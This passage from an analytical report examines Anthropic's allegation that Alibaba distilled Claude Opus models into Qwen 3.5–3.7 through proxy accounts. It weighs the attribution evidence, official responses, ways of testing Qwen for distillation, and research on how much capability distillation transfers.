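The report does not say how many of the collected replies Alibaba kept, which sizes of the three Qwen models it trained on them, at what stage of training, or how much the models improved. A provider cannot tell from its records of requests and replies alone which model a customer later trained, so the statement about Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 needs further evidence.

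Anthropic now lists the same targets as the letter did (agentic tasks, software engineering and long-horizon work) and adds kernel development. In AI, a kernel is usually a small program that carries out one of a model's basic calculations on a chip. Better kernels get more computation out of the same hardware, which would obviously interest a company with a limited supply of advanced chips.

Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude as an assistant in its own AI research. Claude allegedly helped develop Alibaba's internal infrastructure for building models, its training environments for reinforcement learning, and its research on model architecture, the design of the network itself. Most of this is not distillation, because no student model has to learn from Claude's replies. An engineer who asks Claude to repair training software, for example, can use the repaired software directly.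 Paying customers use Claude this way every day, and Anthropic objects to who was doing it and through which accounts. The help could still be valuable to a rival, perhaps as valuable as the training data, but its value can't be judged from the number of exchanges.

The accounts came in two main pools. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, set up in ways that concealed who was using and paying for them. After Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic found that some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that develops AI models. It took this as a sign that several organizations rely on the same proxy services.

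At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. These accounts were far busier than the letter's averages suggest. Traffic at that rate looks much more like automated collection than like a person typing, although a company running software agents for its own business could also reach it.

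Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. That averages about 1.6 million a day over 92 days, more than half the peak rate. Even at the peak rate, 151 million exchanges would have taken at least 50 days. On these figures, the campaign ran steadily for months, and no short burst could account for most of the exchanges.

The total is also far larger than fine-tuning normally uses, at almost 190 times the number of samples in the second round of R1's fine-tuning. Alibaba would have had little use for 151 million separate examples of that kind. The total is probably so high partly because an agent needs many exchanges to complete one task. If the average task took 50, the total would represent about 3 million tasks, and a lab might discard most of those after checking the results. Some exchanges were presumably part of the research assistance as well. Anthropic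 gives no breakdown, so it is impossible to work out how many usable training examples Alibaba obtained.

China's government has rejected accusations of this kind in general terms. *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin two days after the report, carried a commerce ministry statement that the charge of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. The ministry was responding to US officials, who had made that charge, and its statement does not address the details of GTG-16005.

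### Why the second total is so much larger

The letter's total of 28.8 million covers 22 April to 5 June, and the report's total of 151 million covers May to July. Both periods include 1 May to 5 June, so adding the totals would count much of the same traffic twice.

The September report does not mention the letter or its figure, and Anthropic has not explained why the number rose. One possibility is that the campaign grew. If the June count was complete and all 28.8 million exchanges fell within the 36 days that both the letter and the report cover, at least 122 million came in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, an average of about 2.2 million a day. If the letter's traffic was instead spread evenly over its 45 days, only about 23 million exchanges fell within the shared days, and the later average rises to 2.3 million. Either average is about three and a half times the letter's daily average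 but below the reported peak of nearly 3 million, so growth alone could account for the difference.

By 10 June Anthropic knew enough about the campaign to describe it to the Senate, and newspapers around the world carried the accusation two weeks later. If the June count was complete, the traffic then more than tripled, which would be uncomfortable for Anthropic. The campaign's move from the banned pool of accounts to the second one shows how it could have survived a ban, but Anthropic does not say when the move happened or how many accounts the second pool held.

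Another possibility is that Anthropic had missed much of the traffic in June. It says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organization instead of banning them one at a time, which takes investigation. Accounts that looked unconnected in early June may later have turned out to belong to the same operation. If so, the letter's figure was an undercount, and the campaign may have grown much less than the totals suggest, or hardly at all.

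Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. The letter's figure referred to a distillation campaign, and Anthropic describes the September total similarly, as "distillation attacks attributable to Alibaba". But the September case also includes the research assistance, and some of the accounts carried other companies' requests. Anthropic does not say whether the 151 million excludes those exchanges. The account numbers don't show whether the count changed, because the letter gives almost 25,000 accounts, while the report gives nearly 5,000 for the first pool, more than 3,500 for the peak, and no overall total.

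More than one of these explanations may well be true. A weekly count of exchanges from April to July, made with a single method, would show how much of the rise was real, but Anthropic has not published one. Until it does, 28.8 million and 151 million are best read as separate estimates based on different amounts of information, and they are poor evidence that the copying increased fivefold.

### The scale beside that of other labs

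Anthropic has given totals for five other Chinese developers. Its figures cover periods of very different lengths, and each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period | Average per day | Where Anthropic gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 (92 days) | 1.6 million | September report |
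| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 (45 days) | 640,000 | June letter |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 (92 days) | 250,000 | September report |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 | September report |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 | September report |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 | September report |
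| MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated | – | February statement |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated | – | February statement |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated | – | February statement |

Alibaba's total makes up about four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in the September report. It is clearly larger than Moonshot's, which covers the same three months. The comparison with DeepSeek is less clear because DeepSeek's total, less than a tenth of Alibaba's, covers only two weeks. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's average and higher than the rate reported for Alibaba in the June letter. At that rate, DeepSeek would have reached about 80 million exchanges in 92 days. Nothing in the report suggests that it kept up that rate, and Anthropic may have picked those 14 days because they were unusually busy.

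The figures for Zhipu, a developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, show how much a daily average can depend on which days are counted. In addition to the total in the table, Anthropic reports that Zhipu produced over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June. If those ten days fall within the 17 days, as seems likely, Zhipu averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day during them and under 60,000 a day in the remaining week. Counting only the ten days would have made its daily average about 50% higher than it is over all 17.

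The exchanges also differed in kind between campaigns. In most of Zhipu's, Claude cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot's included requests from its own customers, which it allegedly passed to Claude while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's model. Anthropic describes Alibaba's system as built to gather reasoning for fine-tuning, so a larger share of its exchanges may have been usable as training examples, though the report gives no share for any lab.

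Two of the seven labs accused in September have no total for the period. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic would record these exchanges as the traffic of whoever sent the original request, so a count like the one in the table may leave them out of a lab's total. Alibaba's total may likewise omit any exchanges it may have bought in addition to those it collected itself.

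## How well the evidence supports the accusation

Anthropic's totals count requests that reached its own servers. The accusation adds three claims: that the people sending the requests were collecting training material in bulk, that they acted for Alibaba, and that Alibaba trained Qwen models on the replies. Any of these could be true without the others. Alibaba's engineers could have used Claude mainly as a programming assistant. A reseller could have gathered the replies to sell them. Alibaba could also have bought Claude's replies from a data vendor and trained Qwen on them without running any accounts itself.

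### Whether the traffic was training material

The best evidence on this point is the content of the requests, which Anthropic can read. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude put its reasoning between text tags. The tags let a program extract the reasoning from a reply and store it, which a programmer who only wants a bug fixed has little need to do.

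The instruction alone isn't conclusive. Developers often ask a model to write out its steps because this can improve the answer, and coding tools add standard text to every request. Anthropic acknowledged in February that a single distillation prompt can look harmless. Its example was a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any business might request. The prompt became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

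The volume of Alibaba's alleged traffic is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary coding work could produce as much. If a programmer working with a coding agent generates 300 exchanges a day, about 5,300 programmers would produce the 1.6 million exchanges a day that Anthropic reports. Alibaba has more than 100,000 employees.

Staff at Chinese technology companies used Claude for everyday work despite Anthropic's restrictions. Ground News' *Why Alibaba Just Banned Its Employees From Using Anthropic’s Claude Code* relays a Financial Times report that Ant, a financial technology affiliate of Alibaba, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through entities in Singapore. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for work from 10 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*. The ban suggests that some had been using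 it.

The ban took effect on 10 July, during the months that Anthropic counted. Traffic should have dropped after that date if most of it was ordinary programming by Alibaba's staff, but there would be no reason to expect a drop if most of it came from an automated collection system. Daily counts for July would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic has not published them.

Anthropic has not released the requests for outsiders to examine, or said what share of the 151 million exchanges carried the fixed instruction. The same report gives more detail about some other cases. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists web domains, a network address and app names, which other investigators can look up. Its account of the Alibaba case has no such list. Anthropic has a reason to withhold these details, because they would show the operators how Anthropic detected them, but without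 them readers have to trust its description.

If that description is accurate, bulk collection is by far the best explanation for the requests that carried the instruction. It is a poor explanation for the requests in which Claude allegedly helped with Alibaba's own research.

### Whether the operators acted for Alibaba

In February, Anthropic cited four kinds of evidence for its accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax: network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. They differ a good deal in what they can prove.

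Every request arrives from a network address, which Anthropic's servers use to send the reply. An address that belongs to a company's office or data centre links the request to that company. A proxy service hides this link because Anthropic sees only the proxy's address. In the Alibaba case, the first pool of accounts used residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Investigators can still compare addresses across many accounts and over time, and a single direct connection made by mistake may reveal who is behind a proxy.

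The most specific findings in February came from request metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text, such as the account, the time and the software used. Anthropic said it had used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A link to a named employee is much stronger evidence than a link to an address, because a reseller's unrelated customers would have no reason to leave that employee's details in their requests.

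Claude Code may be another source of such clues. Security researchers alleged that it contained hidden code to detect whether a user was in China or connected with a Chinese AI lab, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba cited "back-door" risks when it banned the program. Anthropic has not said whether it used any such signals in its case against Alibaba.

The infrastructure evidence against DeepSeek includes shared payment methods and coordinated request patterns across its accounts. Anthropic took these as a sign that one system was spreading the work among them. Such patterns are good evidence that many accounts belong to a single operation, but they identify the company behind it only if a server, a payment or some other component has a known owner. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

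Other providers can corroborate the accusation if they see the same behaviour on their own systems. Chen and Zhang cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun working together against Chinese distillation. A partner's agreement is stronger evidence if the partner reached it independently. If OpenAI identified Alibaba from its own records, there would be two separate findings. If OpenAI searched its records for addresses that Anthropic had supplied, a match would show that one operation used both companies' models, but the identification of Alibaba would still depend on Anthropic's work.

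Almost none of this evidence is public in the Alibaba case. Anthropic says it attributed its September cases "with high confidence" to specific labs, but it doesn't say which kinds of evidence led it to Alibaba. It doesn't name any researchers, compare dates with Alibaba's product plans, or mention a partner that saw the same operators. Its phrase "operators affiliated with Alibaba" could mean engineers on the Qwen team, employees elsewhere in the group, or a contractor hired to supply data.

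According to Anthropic, the traffic moved quickly from the banned pool of accounts to the second, which suggests that a single customer was behind both. But DeepSeek and Xiaomi shared some of the accounts, so an account alone cannot identify the customer. Anthropic must have sorted at least some of the traffic by the requests themselves, or it would not have noticed the other two companies. This weakens the objection that it mistook a reseller's mixed customers for Alibaba, but doesn't fully answer it, because Anthropic does not explain how it counted requests that it couldn't assign to anyone.

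It is harder to rule out that a reseller ran the collection software and sold the results to Alibaba, because a reseller's requests could look just like a lab's. SenseTime's alleged purchases indicate that a market for such material exists, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying conversations as a more elusive route than direct attacks.

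The research assistance that Anthropic describes is the best published evidence against the reseller explanation, because an outside reseller would not normally be building Alibaba's internal systems. Anthropic does not say whether the same accounts or software sent both the engineering questions and the collection requests. If they did, Alibaba's own staff were very probably responsible.

### What the American agencies add

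The US government has supported the accusation in general terms. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (advisory AA26-251A, 2026) accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They describe a grey market of proxies, bulk purchases of subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and systems that switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

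The agencies describe Alibaba's own campaign in one sentence. They write that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5". The aims they list are better software engineering, customer service dialogue, the creation of images and characters, and ways of combining reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation. They give no number of exchanges or accounts for Alibaba and don't explain how they identified the company.

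This sentence describes an earlier period, older Claude models and partly different aims, so it does not confirm the campaign that, according to Anthropic's letter, began on 22 April 2026. The agencies had information about 2026, because they accuse Z.AI of distilling newer models by the middle of that year. If they are right about late 2025, Alibaba had done something similar before the spring campaign, which makes Anthropic's account more believable. Anthropic did not name Alibaba in February, so it had either not yet traced the earlier activity or chosen not to disclose it.

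It is difficult to judge how independent the agencies' findings are. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they refer to industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that they describe MiniMax turning to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published both details in February. Other material must have come from elsewhere, including the accusations about Gemini and Grok and those against a sixth company, StepFun, which Anthropic did not accuse. The source could be American intelligence, other AI companies or both.

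The agencies' total also looks low compared with Anthropic's. The agencies described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six companies over nearly two years. Two days later, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, which would come to 151 billion tokens if an average exchange contained 1,000. The agencies may have been writing loosely, or they may not have had Anthropic's latest count.

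The "late 2025" date that the NSA, CISA and FBI give for Alibaba may be imprecise, because their dates for DeepSeek don't match the models' release dates. They say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. All four Claude models on their list came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, which could explain the first discrepancy but not the second.

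The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns probably had its "awareness". SecureWorld points out that they present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence that the government ordered or coordinated anything. Three agencies with access to secret information were willing to accuse Alibaba publicly, which deserves some weight, but their advisory gives outsiders nothing new to check about the 2026 campaign.

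### Which Qwen models the traffic could have fed

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the reasoning it collected from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Release dates provide a partial check on this statement. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 model on 16 February. The first Qwen 3.6 model followed in early April, and Opus 4.7 in mid-April. The letter's count of exchanges starts on 22 April, and the September count starts in May.

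| First release of | Could Opus 4.6 have contributed? | Could Opus 4.7 have contributed? | Could the counted exchanges have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (mid-February) | Barely | No | No |
| Qwen 3.6 (early April) | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen 3.7 (after the count began) | Yes | Yes | Only those before its release |

None of the counted exchanges could have gone into the first Qwen 3.5 or 3.6 models. Alibaba would have had only eleven days to collect any uncounted answers from Opus 4.6, filter them, train a large model on them and test the result before releasing the first Qwen 3.5 model. Fine-tuning can be quick, so this is not impossible, but those answers are unlikely to have contributed much.

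Anthropic's statement can still be true. Alibaba releases each version of Qwen in several sizes, but not all at once, so replies from Opus 4.6 could have gone into the later Qwen 3.5 models, and replies from Opus 4.7 into later Qwen 3.6 models. Anthropic's totals also cover selected periods, and it says it has been detecting these campaigns since February. Opus 4.6 was on sale for about two months before the first Qwen 3.6 model appeared, long enough to collect and use a large set of examples.

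Claude's answers could have been used to train Qwen 3.5 in another way. By the agencies' account, Alibaba collected answers in late 2025, which would have been in time for the model's February release. But those answers came from older Claude models, and Anthropic's description of the campaign mentions only Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The dates therefore limit what the large totals can prove. The 151 million exchanges from May to July cannot explain any strong performance by Qwen 3.5. Most of them could have helped only Qwen 3.7, later members of the older families, or models that came afterwards.

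The dates also don't show how Anthropic knows which models Alibaba trained. Engineers may have asked Claude to write or repair the software that processed the transcripts, and shared files that contained the names of the Qwen models. Something similar seems to have happened with SenseTime, which, according to Anthropic, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Files naming the Qwen models in this way would be strong evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's replies, but Anthropic does not say that it has them.

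### What tests of Qwen can show

Alibaba publishes the parameters of many Qwen models, so outsiders can examine them without Anthropic's records. The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. Lambert has explained that a student model that learns to predict Claude's text may also learn to call itself Claude.

Claude has also misidentified itself as Qwen. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, while the alleged campaign was under way. Within hours, when people asked the new model in Chinese what it was, it sometimes answered "Tongyi Qianwen", the Chinese name for Qwen (Gjorgjievski, 2026, *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*). The same reasoning would imply that Anthropic copied Alibaba, but a likelier cause is ordinary training on web pages. These contain many conversations with chatbots that introduce themselves by name, and Chinese pages probably contain a good many with Qwen.

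A slip of this kind is weaker evidence the more often it happens without distillation. Suppose models trained on Claude's answers call themselves Claude in 5% of trials, and models trained only on web text do so in 2%. A single slip then multiplies the odds of distillation by 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. Someone who initially put the probability of distillation at 50% would raise it to about 71%, which is far from proof.

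Similarity of style is a more informative signal. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier identified the source of new texts correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Models therefore have recognizable patterns of wording, and a student model can acquire them from its teacher.

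But a resemblance between two models does not show how one acquired the other's habits. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in 2025 that its classifier matched 74.2% of the DeepSeek R1 texts it tested to OpenAI's style. That result would be expected if DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but it also fits DeepSeek's explanation that its base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web. A finding that Qwen writes like Claude would be ambiguous for the same reason, because people post Claude's answers on websites, in public code and in free training sets.

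A style test can also miss copying. A developer can have another model reword the teacher's answers before training on them, and later reinforcement learning changes the student's wording again. A Qwen model might therefore have learned programming skills from Claude's answers without sounding like Claude.

More precise tests use the student's probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model. The tester takes Claude's answers to a set of private prompts, along with answers of similar quality from another model, and calculates

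score = average log q(Claude's tokens) − average log q(the other model's tokens)

where q is the probability that Qwen gives to each token. Suppose an older Qwen model averages −1.10 on both sets of answers, so its score is 0. A newer one averages −0.80 on Claude's answers and −0.95 on the other model's, for a score of 0.15. The newer model predicts both kinds of text better, as newer models usually do, but it has improved more on Claude's. Repeating the test on models from labs that nobody has accused would show whether the whole industry has moved in the same direction.

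Even a clear result from such a test would show only that Claude's text had reached Qwen somehow. Copies on the web, public training sets, conversations bought from resellers and secret accounts would all affect the score in the same direction. The test could therefore strengthen the claim that Qwen learned from Claude, but not the claim that Alibaba ran the accounts.

A provider can get around this problem by marking its replies to the suspected accounts, and only those. It does this by choosing between equally good wordings according to a secret pattern. Suppose a tester then checks 1,000 places where a model chooses between two such wordings. A model that wasn't trained on the marked replies should pick the marked wording about 500 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. A model that picks it 560 times is nearly four standard deviations above that, which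 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The marked replies could still have come through a reseller, or from the web if they had leaked there, so the result would show that replies to those accounts had reached Qwen, but not who had run the accounts. Anthropic's description of the Alibaba case doesn't mention such a test.

### How Alibaba and China have replied

Alibaba has not publicly confirmed or denied the details. It did not answer reporters in June, and Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic's Claude Code as of July 10* (2026) noted on 8 July that the company had still not addressed the allegation. In September, none of the six companies in the agencies' advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba appears not to have commented on the allegation since. Its ban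 on Claude Code was a complaint about Anthropic's software and did not address the accusation.

Alibaba's silence is weak evidence. The company is in a lawsuit with the US Defense Department, so it has good legal reasons to say little whether or not Anthropic's allegation is true.

Chinese officials have rejected the allegations on behalf of the whole industry. On 24 April, two months before the accusation against Alibaba became public, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the White House memo by calling the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Chen and Zhang. Guo urged the United States to respect the facts and choose cooperation over containment. In September, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the agencies' advisory in almost the same terms, The Next Web reports.

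The commerce ministry addressed the substance a little more when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation of the ministry's response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to its summary, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Distillation is widespread, but that doesn't support the denial, which a ministry would also find hard to verify for every lab in the country. Martindale reports that in September China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

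Tian Feng, a former SenseTime research head, told the Global Times in June that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources and better algorithms. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and called for international rules that separate legitimate innovation from malicious infringement. The newspaper added that Anthropic had paid to settle a copyright case, but that is irrelevant to who sent the requests. Neither Tian nor the officials offered another explanation for the accounts, the fixed instruction or the traffic.

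DeepSeek's denial in 2025 was more useful because it came with a training method that other labs could try. Alibaba could similarly state where the reasoning examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 came from.

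## How much ability distillation passes on

Even if Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers, the effect on Qwen could have been large or barely noticeable. The wider argument that Chinese labs keep up with American ones largely by copying them depends on the size of that effect.

### Two accounts of how Chinese labs keep up

Anthropic says distillation gives a lab the abilities of a leading model for a fraction of the time, computing power and money needed to develop them independently. According to CyberScoop, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

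The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a fuller case in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). Its main technical argument is that the gains compound, because fine-tuning on good solutions makes reinforcement learning more productive, and the developer can then use the results in the next model's initial training. CNAS also argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market have put great effort into these campaigns, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they brought no benefit. It adds that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed than America's, so Chinese labs may depend on American models for training data.

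The labs' behaviour shows that they expect some benefit, but even a modest one would justify the effort. As Lambert points out, a lab that can't buy enough chips can in effect get more computing power by paying for another company's model, and evading an access ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

Lambert wrote in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve after a model's initial training. The labs' published research shows they are very good at reinforcement learning. He also describes adding a teacher's answers to a training programme as a research problem in itself, because a particular teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse. In a later article he argued that distillation's share of the improvement over the base model is shrinking. Fine-tuning accounted for far more of that improvement before labs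 expanded reinforcement learning.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that a teacher's answers mostly provide a "cold start", enough initial skill for some of the student's attempts to succeed, and that reinforcement learning then produces the big improvements. The cold start is optional, since DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with slightly odd results. A lab can also sample many attempts from its own model and fine-tune it on the successful ones, or pay experts to write solutions, as American labs do. According to the essay, Chinese labs use American models instead because experts are slower, more expensive and more trouble.

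Each of these writers has a stake in the issue. Anthropic sells the model it accuses others of copying, the essay's author says Zyphra distils too, and Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on other models' outputs.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Anthropic and CNAS mainly ask how much ability passes from teacher to student, while the sceptics ask how much a lab would lose without the teacher. A lab could take most of its fine-tuning examples from Claude and still lose little if another source were nearly as good. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for those inside large technology companies. Alibaba is one of those large companies, so general claims that Chinese labs depend on distillation may be less true of it than of Moonshot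 or MiniMax.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested a belief then common in the technology industry, that anyone could cheaply reproduce ChatGPT by training a small model on its answers. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

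The copies did much worse on tests with known answers than they had with the crowd workers, who had mainly judged confidence and layout. In general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the copies scored no higher than the base models they started from, and sometimes lower, however much ChatGPT text the researchers added. Scores rose steadily with larger base models. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, a copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

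Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation passes on a model's style far more readily than its knowledge. In one experiment, however, they fine-tuned a model only on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had written to resemble the factual questions in one of the tests. The model's accuracy on that test rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. Imitation could therefore already copy a narrow ability in 2023, but not a model's whole range of abilities. The researchers thought copying the whole range would take a far larger and more varied set of answers, or a better base model.

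DeepSeek had both by January 2025. Alongside R1 it published a set of smaller models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. Several of the students were Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the scores of R1 and four of these students on competition mathematics (AIME), an easier mathematics test (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

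| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten percentage points of R1 on every test. DeepSeek trained the students on R1's text, which is the only material an API customer could get, although Epoch AI's notes describe them as trained on R1's full probabilities. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning traces, and a customer of Claude normally doesn't get Claude's.

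These results showed that the pessimism of 2023 about distillation was wrong for reasoning, at least on problems with definite answers. It's unclear which change was responsible, because DeepSeek had better base models, included the reasoning in its training text, concentrated on such problems and used about 25 times as much text as the Berkeley team's largest set.

Epoch AI also estimated the gain as a saving in computing power. On GPQA, a Qwen student needed several times less initial training than an ordinary model with the same score. On MATH, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. This wide spread suggests that the students had learned to do well on these particular tests. Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so a factor of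 six is an upper limit on what distillation saved.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs several-fold overall, but by less than tenfold, though it calls this guess weak. That reduction is large, but probably not enough to close the gap between American and Chinese labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### A formula for the student's performance

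Apple and Oxford researchers have studied the gain more systematically. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better predictions, and found a formula that matched the students' results to within about 1%:

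L(student) = L(teacher) + G × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

G = L(teacher)^(−c₀) × (1 + (L(teacher) ÷ (d₁ × L(alone)))^(1 ÷ f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L(alone) is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on D tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

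The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall, because the student imitates imperfectly. The shortfall shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, but each doubling helps less than the one before. The factor G makes the shortfall grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

A better teacher therefore gives the student a lower loss to aim for, but the student also falls further short of it. In an invented example, a student whose teacher has a loss of 2.4 falls short by 0.2 and ends up at 2.6. With a better teacher, whose loss is 2.2, the same student falls short by 0.45 and ends up at 2.65, which is a worse result. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and observed it in their experiments. It depends on how well the student can learn, which reflects both its size and the amount of text it trains on.

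They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough text and computing power. If a developer has to train a teacher to produce only one student, ordinary training is better from the start. Distillation is better when the teacher already exists and the budget is limited, and the budget at which it stops helping is higher for larger students. A Chinese lab using Claude is in that position, since Anthropic has already paid to train the teacher.

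Nobody can calculate Qwen's gain from this formula, though. In these experiments, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during initial training, and researchers measured how well they predicted web text. A lab fine-tuning on Claude's answers gets less information per token and wants a model that can fix software.

### What decides the gain

A student's size matters most on hard problems. In DeepSeek's experiment, the student with 7 billion parameters reached 95% of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only 70% of its score on AIME. The smallest student did little better than guessing on GPQA, whose questions have four options. Size also limits how many facts a model can remember. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Alibaba trains large models as well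 as small ones, so size alone would not have prevented its best models from learning a good deal from Claude.

A student model may be unable to learn from a teacher that is far ahead of it, and it has little to gain from one that is only about as good at the task. Lambert therefore expects fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers to help most when a lab enters a field where it is behind. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark that American models lead by a wide margin. In February he thought Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any rival at working as an agent, but he expected that advantage to fade within months, as it already had in mathematics. If he is right, Claude's answers were more useful to Alibaba in early 2026 than the same number would be a year later.

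The quality of the data depends partly on the prompts. Gudibande and colleagues found that a large, varied set of chat conversations was nearly useless for improving answers to factual questions, while 6,000 well-targeted examples worked. Quality also depends on whether the developer can recognize a bad answer. A program can check software or mathematics, but no comparable check exists for a legal opinion or an essay, so more errors remain in the data and a student model may learn to give wrong answers that sound right.

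When a program can check the results of a task, the lab can also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, the combination that worked best for Javaheri and colleagues. This applies to software engineering, the main ability Alibaba allegedly sought.

### What Anthropic has published about the gain

In its September report, Anthropic wrote that its own research had found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It did not name the student models, give their scores or say which campaign it was comparing against. The totals it reported ranged from 400,000 exchanges for Xiaomi to 151 million for Alibaba, and a gain from 300,000 exchanges would be much more striking than one from 100 million.

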